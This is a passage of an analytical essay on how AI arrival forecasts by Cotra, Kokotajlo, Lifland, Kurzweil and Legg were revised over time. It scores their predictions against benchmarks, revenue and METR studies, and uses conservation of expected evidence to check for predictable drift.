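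The last reason was that she had mistakenly set her starting value for computation per dollar in 2020 too low, by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which multiply to more than nine. Although this reason came last on the list, correcting the error brings the curve forward by two to four years.

None of the seven was a new measurement of algorithmic progress, the input that Alexander later blamed for most of the report's error.

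### Her reasons for expecting it later

Cotra also listed reasons for longer timelines, which she judged a lot weaker than her reasons for shorter ones. She was somewhat surprised that companies had not done more to commercialise language models, for instance as assistants that write emails or do simple shopping. Either the models were less impressive than they had seemed to her, or turning a capable model into economic value was harder than she had believed.

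She had also learned that large models need more data than she had assumed. In her report, the number of training examples grew with model size to the power of 0.8, so a model 100 times larger would need about 40 times as much data. In 2022, work on a model called Chinchilla indicated that data should grow in proportion to model size, so the larger model would need 100 times as much.

Readers found it strange that a discovery about how to train models more efficiently would push her date later, since developers could keep using the old method. It had this effect because Cotra had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now needed more data. If she had fixed a level of performance instead, the better method would have reached it with less compute. One reader concluded that she was relying too heavily on the brain comparison, which seems fair, although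 she treated this as only a minor consideration.

Cotra had not adopted every belief common among people with short timelines. She still expected AI to become more general gradually, rather than suddenly after someone discovered some core of intelligence. She gave only about a 15% chance that training the first transformative system would cost less than $10 billion.

### Arrival dates after 2022

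In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue with Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch, Cotra gave a median of 13 years (about 2036) until AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo said four years and Erdil 40.

Cotra's 2040 and 2036 forecasts were for different events, so the four-year difference is not a direct measure of how much her views changed. Automating 99% of remote jobs, the event in the later forecast, looks closer to the demanding definition of transformative AI she used in 2020 than to the lower bar she adopted in 2022. If it is harder than meeting the 2022 bar, her views had moved by more than four years. However, AI that could do those jobs would not necessarily have transformed the economy yet.

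The closest thing to a more recent date is a forum comment in which Cotra said her timelines had become roughly similar to another forecaster's, with her 25% date perhaps a year later and her median one or two years later. Figures used in the discussion imply that she gave about a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032, roughly five times the probabilities from the 2020 model for those years. But these dates were for a milestone substantially weaker than transformative AI, and one participant would have added about two years to reach transformative AI. If Cotra agreed about that gap, her comparable median would be around 2033 or 2034.

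### Her predictions for 2025 and 2026

Cotra has also begun to forecast what AI will do within a single year. These predictions give little direct information about when transformative AI will arrive, but they can be scored when the year ends, so they test her judgment in a way that her arrival dates can't yet.

In December 2024, Cotra answered a set of questions about the end of 2025, and she scored her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. About a week after she made her prediction, OpenAI announced a jump in the score on that benchmark from about 2% to about 24%.

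Cotra's revenue forecast was much too low. She expected the leading AI companies' annualised revenue to grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. Her starting figure may explain some of the miss, since a friend of hers put it higher, at about $6.4 billion. Applying her growth rate to that figure gives about $24 billion, which is still too low but closer. In 2022 she had cited weak commercialisation as a reason for later dates, and by the end of 2025 that reason had largely disappeared.

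For 2026, Cotra mostly extended existing trends. METR, the organisation where she now works, measures AI capabilities. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model can complete it in about half of attempts. The best reported figure in January was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles.

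She withdrew the forecast by early March, in another post on Planned Obsolescence (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after its predecessor, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She now guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours in December. That would take about three doublings in ten months, or one roughly every three months, which is about twice the pace she had started from in January. She doubted that her colleagues at METR could build enough long tasks in time to check the forecast.

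Her forecast of the more extreme outcomes moved much less. In January she had given a 10% chance that by the end of the year a leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and have its progress slow by less than a quarter. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she again thought 10% was about right. In her view, long software tasks were only part of the staff's work, and AI systems still seemed worse than human researchers at judgment and creativity. The jump from 24 to 100 hours was therefore not a revision of her arrival date.

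She had also made ten predictions about particular tasks, one easier and one harder in each of five fields. She thought each easier task about 80% likely by the end of 2026 and each harder one about 20% likely. Planned Obsolescence (2026) includes her scoring of these predictions as of August 13, done with a lot of help from two AI models.

| Field | Easier task | Status in August | Harder task | Status in August |
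|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game | Not done |
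| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguable |

The outcome of the prediction about the mathematics paper is arguable. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the systems could explain the results well enough to write the paper. Cotra thought AI had surpassed the prediction in spirit.

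She judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The tally alone gives weaker support for that. Her probabilities implied about five successes by December, or about three by mid-August at a steady pace, and the table has three or four, depending on the paper. She also considered how decisively AI passed the mathematical milestones, which a count leaves out.

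Cotra did not think she should automatically raise her probabilities for the extreme outcomes in response. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. People she respected had also told her in January that these probabilities were probably somewhat too high.

Even so, her January 2026 numbers were well above what her 2022 forecast implied. In that forecast, transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 and another 5% chance of arriving between then and 2030. Since it had not arrived by January 2026, the forecast implied a chance of between 1% and 3% for the coming year, depending on whether "by 2026" included 2026 itself. Cotra instead gave a 5% chance that an AI better than the world's leading expert in every field would exist by the end of that year.

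## How did the forecasts of the AI 2027 authors change?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have revised their dates more often than Cotra, both earlier and later. They are best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario they published with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean on 3 April 2025. It has two endings, one in which AI companies race ahead and one in which they slow down. The authors drew on trend extrapolations, wargames and comments from experts. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and started again. Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten, a reader who didn't check its date could have mistaken it for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. Lifland ranks first in the forecasting initiative run by RAND, an American research organisation.

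### The two records

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project listed the median dates for AGI that the two men could find or remember. Kokotajlo's first two are inferences from his entries on Metaculus, a forecasting website. In the table, "later account" means the forecaster was describing an earlier view.

| Forecaster | Date | Median | Stated reason | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2018 | about 2070 | None | Inferred from Metaculus |
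| | Early 2020 | about 2050 | None | Inferred from Metaculus |
| | November 2020 | 2030, for a "point of no return" and not for AGI | None | Statement at the time |
| | August 2021 | 2029 | None | Later account |
| | December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | None, but the drop came after he joined OpenAI | Several statements at the time |
| | February 2025 | 2028 | The benchmarks-and-gaps argument; slower gains from pretraining | Statement at the time |
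| | August 2025 | End of 2029 | Broad agreement with Ryan Greenblatt's reasoning | Statement at the time |
| | November 2025 | about 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* | Statement at the time |
| | January 2026 | December 2030 | A new model, weighed against intuition | Published forecast |
| Lifland | 2021 | 2060, for transformative AI | Suspicion that people in AI safety lean towards early dates | Later account |
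| | July 2022 | 2050 | Faster progress than he expected on two benchmarks | Statement at the time |
| | January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten; probably GPT-4 and Cotra's revision | Workshop survey |
| | Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner | Later account |
| | December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the group's model; high scores on a research benchmark | Later account |
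| | April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model, with an allowance for its mistakes | Later account |
| | July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI slowed some developers | Later account |
| | November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model | Statement at the time |
| | January 2026 | January 2035 | The new model, with adjustments | Published forecast |

The largest revisions are the least well explained. Kokotajlo's list gives no reasons for his revisions before 2025, which took his forecast from about 2070 to 2027. Lifland cannot say for certain why his forecast moved by 12 years between 2022 and 2024. Both men gave much fuller reasons for their smaller revisions in 2025, when they were maintaining a public model and other people were checking it.

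### Why the dates moved later in 2025

Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 mainly because of an argument called benchmarks and gaps, which Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing. The forecaster first estimates when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which METR had compared AI systems with human experts. An AI could do so and still be unable to replace a company's engineers, because real codebases are larger, feedback on real projects comes more slowly, and the AI also has to be cheap and fast enough to use on a large scale. The forecaster therefore estimates how long each of these gaps will take to close and adds these times to the first estimate.

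The same work had moved Lifland's forecast in the opposite direction. In December 2024, he saw that early results from the model gave sooner dates than he had expected, and he moved his median from 2035 to 2032. In February 2025, the argument led Kokotajlo to add a year to his median.

Kokotajlo suspected that he found the argument convincing because of what he had already seen of pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. For years developers had gained a lot by making this stage larger, but by early 2025 the gains seemed to be shrinking.

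By August his forecast was the end of 2029. He had talked to Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and recommended Greenblatt's reasoning, though his own numbers differed somewhat. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt argued that AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and that even if it did, there would probably be too little time left to automate all of AI research. He had also thought it quite plausible that 2025 would bring unusually fast progress, and it had not. He now thought that most scenarios with full automation before 2028 required a breakthrough that broke the existing trend. He saw a reasonable case that the year's evidence should raise the chance of automation by 2033, because the trend had become more trustworthy, but he didn't think this outweighed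 the disappointments.

No-news lengthening explains only a small part of these moves. Kokotajlo's median moved by two and a half years between February 2025 and January 2026, and no-news lengthening accounts for perhaps half a year of that.

### The study of slowed developers

Lifland gave two reasons for moving his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025: corrections to the model and what he called "downlift". "Downlift" refers to a randomised trial that METR published that month. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. Developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the tools. They had expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the tools had cut it by 20%.

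This mattered to Lifland because his model relied on AI speeding up research well before it could do all the coding. If the tools of early 2025 slowed good programmers down, the speed-up started from a lower level than he had assumed. But the trial covered only a small number of people working on code they knew very well, where an assistant has the least to add.

The result also did not hold for long. By early 2026 METR estimated that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, a figure the AI Futures Project later cited. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might forbid them to use it. The finding about the developers' beliefs has held up better, and it is a reason for caution about later forecasts, which rely on employees' reports of their own speed.

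### What was wrong with the published model

The model published with *AI 2027* forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. This is an AI that matches a company with 30 times its current number of programmers, all as good as its current best one and working 30 times faster. One version of the model used benchmarks and gaps. The other extended METR's trend in time horizons to the task length that the authors thought a superhuman coder would need to handle. Lifland's medians from the two versions were 2027 and 2028.

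In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. One of its main targets was the assumption, used in many of the simulations, that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. A curve of this kind reaches infinity on a fixed date. Suppose the next doubling takes 4.5 months. The time needed for any number of further doublings is then

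4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ...) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months at most

On this curve, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, take 29 months. If today's AI had a horizon a thousand times shorter, it would need 20 doublings, which would take 40 months. The ten extra doublings add only about ten months, compared with 45 at a steady pace. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on how capable AI is now. The critique also found that the curve fitted METR's past measurements badly.

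The group corrected the model but kept an accelerating curve. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) repeats the group's argument that some future AI will outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must eventually become infinite. That may be right, but it doesn't establish how soon the acceleration begins. Replacing the accelerating curve with a steady one, while keeping Kokotajlo's other assumptions, delayed the forecast date for an automated coder by five years, to 2034.

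The model that the group released at the end of 2025 contained much larger corrections. With Lifland's median inputs and an accelerating horizon, the old version had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new version moved that date to December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year delay roughly as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before it automates all coding | 2 years |
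| New estimates for inputs, mostly concerning time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The first change had two causes. One was that the old model assumed, without the authors realising it, that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would also permanently improve twice as fast. But the easiest improvements come first, so a constant research effort brings smaller and smaller gains.

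The old model had also overestimated how much AI would help on the way to a superhuman coder. In that model, an AI halfway there provided half of the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale, so a 16-fold final speed-up would mean a fourfold one at the halfway point. The new model gives much smaller gains at that stage. About half of the difference came from a bug in the old code, and the rest from a choice the authors later considered too optimistic.

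Only about 0.6 of the five years came from seeing time horizons grow more slowly than the old model predicted. The group says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. The authors could have made most of these corrections in April 2025 if they had noticed the problems.

Lifland had at least guessed the direction of the mistakes, since his own median for the superhuman coder, 2030, was later than either version's. But his AGI date also moved because he came to expect a longer gap between automated coding and AGI. In April 2025 he expected AGI one year after the superhuman coder, while in January 2026 he expected it almost three years after the automated coder, a somewhat weaker milestone. His date for automated coding moved by a little under two years, and the gap grew by about the same amount.

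The wait depends on whether improvements in AI speed up further improvement. In the old model, once AI had automated its own research, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only better research judgment were driving it, but in 38% of the simulations the doublings still get faster.

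### A revision announced in advance

Contrary to the new model, Kokotajlo felt that an automated coder could not be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. But he thought his intuitions were probably wrong and mostly adopted the model's dates. On 30 December 2025 he gave AGI a 9% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of not having arrived by 2050.

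He also wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat earlier dates. He planned to return to the question within one to three months and expected his next revision to shorten his timelines. This is the closest either record comes to an announcement of a predictable revision.

His expectation could still have been sound if he also saw a smaller chance of a larger move later, and he may have had something like this in mind. He thought benchmark trends would probably slow within a year or two, and said he would move his forecast earlier if they did not. But a forecast should already reflect any information that points one way. He listed that information among the considerations he had weighed, so if he gave it full weight, it was no reason to expect another move in the same direction.

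### The return to earlier dates

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 2 April 2026, mainly revised the forecast for the automated coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The August update changed the forecast for this milestone again.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's median |
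|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland.

The main evidence was that time horizons had kept growing quickly. METR's updated measurements showed a faster trend, and recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had stayed on it. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. If growth is steady, Kokotajlo's change cuts the remaining wait by 27%.

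Kokotajlo also shortened the tasks an AI must be able to do, with 80% reliability, to count as an automated coder. After seeing Opus 4.6, he lowered the threshold from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace. The change is harder for others to check than the new doubling time, because it was a judgment about what the measurements mean, prompted by how impressive the model seemed.

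The group also cited evidence beyond benchmarks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Events seemed to be moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would mean the automated coder arrived in 2028. Some company researchers whom the group respected also kept predicting that AI would soon automate AI research, but the group gave this little weight.

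Four months later the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* introduced a method that Kokotajlo had wished for in December. It extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method tracks the part above 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

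Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, and a date of May 2028.

The weak point is today's uplift, for which estimates differ widely. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. METR's range of 1.04 to 1.2 would put it between May 2029 and April 2030.

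The doubling time has a similar problem. Reported uplift at Anthropic had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The AI Futures Project accepts that employees probably overestimate uplift, but argues that this hardly affects the growth rate unless the bias is growing. This argument is weaker when the starting figure is so close to 1. A reported uplift of 1.25 corresponds to saving 20% of one's time, which is what developers in METR's 2025 trial believed they were saving while the tools were slowing them down. If the true starting figure was 1 or less, the trend has no meaningful doubling time. Kokotajlo did use a slower rate than the surveys imply, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

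He was struck that uplift, time horizons and a third method based on company revenue all gave him similar dates. The agreement is modest evidence at best, since he chose the inputs for all three. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. By August they also estimated that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Uplift lagged far behind the other measures, partly because they had lowered their estimate of its level at the start of the scenario.

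The changes in these medians are small compared with the width of the distributions. In August, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

### The jump of November 2026

On 10 November, less than three months after the August update, the group changed its forecasts again, this time by much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, earlier than any of his colleagues, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Now every author thought it would probably happen in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI development. They gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance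 of arriving before 2028, so anyone at the top of that range now has a median no later than 2027.

Their biggest reason was a METR report published five days earlier. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical rate and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Making each employee 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress much less, because progress also depends on computing power.

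Kokotajlo's version of the August model, which was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. To see what the report implied, the group kept its existing model and discarded the simulated futures that did not match the 1.7-fold speed-up. The median date for the superhuman AI researcher in the remaining futures was February 2027. The date was later when the group also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, because this ruled out many of the futures with the fastest growth.

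A forecaster who trusts her model should respond to new evidence this way. But an event that was very unlikely under the model is also a reason to doubt the model. The authors looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion. They also tried several simpler extrapolations that did not depend on the full model, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these used Anthropic's data or METR's study of Anthropic, so they are not independent confirmations.

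METR's estimate is uncertain. Its researchers would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and at the lower end AI's contribution would be far less remarkable. Outsiders cannot examine the most important evidence, which Anthropic redacted as proprietary. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

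Some critics thought that the revision was right but late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator thezvi wrote that many people were correcting an earlier failure to update and should have moved months before. AI companies had already said that their research was accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi noted that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks before the METR report. It was reasonable to wait for an independent check, since Anthropic was reporting on itself, but a forecaster who found its figure even moderately believable should have made part of the move in September. Even thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%, and worried that some people were now going too far.

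Naam doubted the direction of the revision. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compared the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real research is messier. He used little or no data from Anthropic, because it had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The METR report covered only Anthropic, so progress may have accelerated at Anthropic but not at OpenAI.

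## What do the unchanged forecasts of Kurzweil and Legg show?

Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg has named 2028 since 2009. Their dates have been steadier than those of forecasters who change theirs every few months, several of whom had arrived at about the same years by late 2026. But Kurzweil gave a much wider range before he settled on 2029. Legg has used 2028 for more than one kind of estimate and perhaps for more than one kind of AI, and he raised his probability for it in November 2026.

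### Kurzweil's date and his bet

In the Turing test, a computer tries to convince human judges, by text alone, that it is a person. In *Passing the Turing Test*, a chapter of his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil distinguished four levels of success. At the third level, a computer arguably passes but people dispute the method. At the fourth, no reasonable person who knows the field doubts that computers can pass. He expected reports of third-level passes to begin between 2000 and 2010, and expected computers to reach the fourth level "sometime between 2020 and 2070".

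Kurzweil gave the single date of 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 and again in a 2005 book, according to his *The Singularity is Nearer*. That date falls in the first fifth of the range he gave in 1990, so he did revise his forecast. The revision made it far narrower and, unless he had already put most of the probability on the 2020s, much earlier.

Kurzweil's argument started from hardware. *'Human' machines*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of his 1999 book, reported that he expected a $1,000 computer to match the processing power of a human brain by 2020 to 2025. He thought people would be able to scan a whole brain by then, and that working out how the brain works would supply the software. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, quotes his 2005 conclusion that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

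In 2002 Kurzweil made a public bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. Kurzweil wins if a computer does both before the end of 2029.

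The rules require at least three trials per session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. A committee that includes Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they choose, will settle the details. Even if a computer passed, that wouldn't show that AGI exists. Kapor wrote in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that the computer has to communicate by text at least as competently as a person. A system could do that without being able to run a research project, and one capable of running a project might fail the test because it didn't sound human.

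Kurzweil has not used weak results to claim that his forecast came true. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed an easier version of the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he judged the chatbot inadequate, published a transcript, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. He had predicted much the same in 1990, though he expected the first such claims a few years sooner.

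Kurzweil attached no probability to his 1990 range or to the date in the bet, and does not seem to have given one since. If he and Kapor put up equal shares of the roughly $20,000 at stake, he presumably thought he was more likely than not to win, but his probability could have been anywhere from 51% to 99%. He may also have had other reasons to bet, since the money goes to charity and a famous bet is good publicity for both sides. In July 2025, traders on the forecasting site Manifold gave him a 60% chance in the market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, but this is the traders' estimate rather than his own.

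In 2030 anyone will be able to check whether Kurzweil was right, but nobody can check his record for predictable drift. Conservation of expected evidence restricts how his credences may move, and he never published them. He would have said "by 2029" every time if his credence had risen from 55% in 1999 to 70% in 2012 and 95% in 2025, or if it had fallen from 95% to 55%.

Kurzweil's shorter-range predictions don't fill this gap. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports how he graded 108 predictions he had made in 1999 about 2009. He judged 89 entirely correct, 13 essentially correct and only one plainly wrong. The magazine found the predictions difficult and contentious to score, and a forecaster is not the best judge of his own predictions. But even if an independent judge had agreed with every grade, we still wouldn't know how sure Kurzweil was of 2029 or whether he had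 become surer.

### What changed behind Legg's 2028

Legg did publish probabilities, so there is more to work with.

| When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| About 2000 to 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | 2025 |
| December 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Most likely year about 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 |
| 2011, in an interview | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
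| December 2011 | Human-level AGI | "Unchanged": most likely year 2025, mean 2028 |
| October 2023 | AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| March 2024 | AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| November 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028 |

EDRM's *Shane Legg's Vision* (2023) reports that Legg first estimated a 50% chance by 2028 more than twenty years earlier, under the influence of Kurzweil's 1999 book. Kurzweil did influence him, but the 2028 estimate is more recent than that. In December 2009, Legg wrote on his blog that he had predicted 2025 for the past ten years. He then worked out his beliefs more systematically and got a mean of 2028. He said the mean was later because he gave some probability to the 2030s, not because he had become more pessimistic.

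Legg first gave 2028 as a mean, but in the 2011 interview it was a median, and the rest of the distribution had changed too. In 2009 he had given a 90% chance that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. In the interview he left 10% for the years after 2050, even though he was asked to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress. At the end of 2011 he again gave 2028 as the mean and called his prediction unchanged.

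The researcher Carl Shulman had objected to Legg's 2009 range at once, asking in the blog's comments whether people of similar ability and knowledge would agree with it. If they wouldn't, he argued, Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed before he could be 90% sure of an 18-year window. Legg replied that very few people followed neuroscience, AGI and the growth of computing power together, and that those he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he conceded that his sample was probably biased. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience who disagreed strongly. Legg answered that Tenenbaum approached the subject from cognitive science, which Legg did not expect to help much.

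Shulman had the stronger argument. Legg's reasons for discounting Tenenbaum were reasons to favour his own view, but they didn't come close to justifying 90%. Legg's answer in the interview was wide enough to meet the objection, whether or not Shulman's comment influenced it.

The event Legg was forecasting may also have changed. In 2011 he called "human level" a rather vague term, because a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. By March 2024, according to AI Business' *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), he was defining AGI as a system that can match the range of human mental abilities and perhaps go beyond it. In December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he split the term in two. Minimal AGI handles the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while full AGI covers the whole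 range of human thought, including feats such as new scientific theories. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. He said this on Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), whose summary puts full AGI within a decade.

If Legg used "roughly human level" to mean minimal AGI, his date has not moved. If he meant something close to full AGI, his date has moved from 2028 to between about 2031 and 2034. The first reading seems more natural, since an ordinary person does not come up with new scientific theories, but his early statements don't make clear which he meant.

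Legg also made a much shorter-term prediction. At the end of 2011, he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. Readers who checked the prediction after eight years found rudimentary learned versions of each ability, but no single system that combined them. In 2022 DeepMind published Gato, one network that could play video games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm. Some of these readers counted it as a near match, about three years late, and one thought somebody could have built such a system in 2019 by trying hard. This is a fairly good result for the forecast, although Legg's own company built Gato.

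### Carrying the 2011 forecast forward

At the end of 2011 Legg specified that his forecast was log-normal. This is a distribution in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so that it has a long tail of late dates. Two numbers determine its shape, μ and σ, and with the waiting time in years

most likely time = e^(μ − σ²)

median time = e^μ

mean time = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Legg didn't give a starting point. If the waiting time runs from the end of 2011, and "2025" and "2028" mean the beginning of those years, the most likely time is 13 years and the mean is 16. The ratio of the mean to the most likely time is e^(1.5σ²) = 16/13, so σ is about 0.37 and μ about 2.70.

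| | As seen at the end of 2011 | After no AGI by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2025 | 43.1% | 0% |
| AGI by the end of 2028 | 63.6% | 36% |
| Median date | End of 2026 | Mid-2030 |

The 36% comes from removing the futures in which AGI had already arrived:

(63.6 − 43.1) ÷ (100 − 43.1) = 36%

In December 2025, someone who had adopted Legg's forecast in 2011 and had since learned only that AGI had not arrived should therefore have put the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 36%. Legg put it at 50%. That raises the odds from 0.36/0.64 to 1, so the other evidence from those 14 years must have favoured early arrival by a factor of about 1.8. Cotra's announced revision in 2022 implied a factor of about 3 for AI by 2036. Legg made a smaller revision of the same kind, but it was hidden because he didn't announce it and kept the same forecast year.

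The result depends somewhat on assumptions about dates. If the two years mean mid-2025 and mid-2028, the 36% falls to 35%. If they mean the ends of those years, it falls to 33%, and the factor rises to about 2. The meaning of "by 2028" matters more. If Legg meant before 2028 begins, his old forecast implies 25%, and the factor is 3.

Starting from the 2011 interview makes an even larger difference. A log-normal curve with a median at the end of 2028 and a σ of 0.67 passes very close to the three points he gave. Given no AGI by the end of 2025, the curve implies only about a 19% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, with a median in late 2035. Raising that chance to 50% means multiplying the odds by more than 4. His two statements from the same year lead to quite different conclusions about how far he later moved, even though both mention 2028.

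If his 2011 forecasts were for something more demanding than minimal AGI, part of the factor by which they moved is due to the easier target, and less of it is due to evidence.

None of this shows that Legg reasoned badly. Deep learning improved enormously between 2011 and 2025, which presumably gave him some reason to raise his credence. But keeping the same number for so long is justified only if good news offset no-news lengthening almost exactly every year. He may have recalculated each time and found that it did. It seems at least as likely that he was known for a number and saw no strong reason to change it.

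In late November 2026, however, he raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. The change came during a run of scientific results produced with AI, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof ran to more than 17 million lines of machine-checkable code, and by 27 November a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found no fault in his main technical checks. The run also included work in physics, much of which other researchers had yet to verify. VentureBeat noted in *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) that people were still choosing the problems and supplying the initial strategies.

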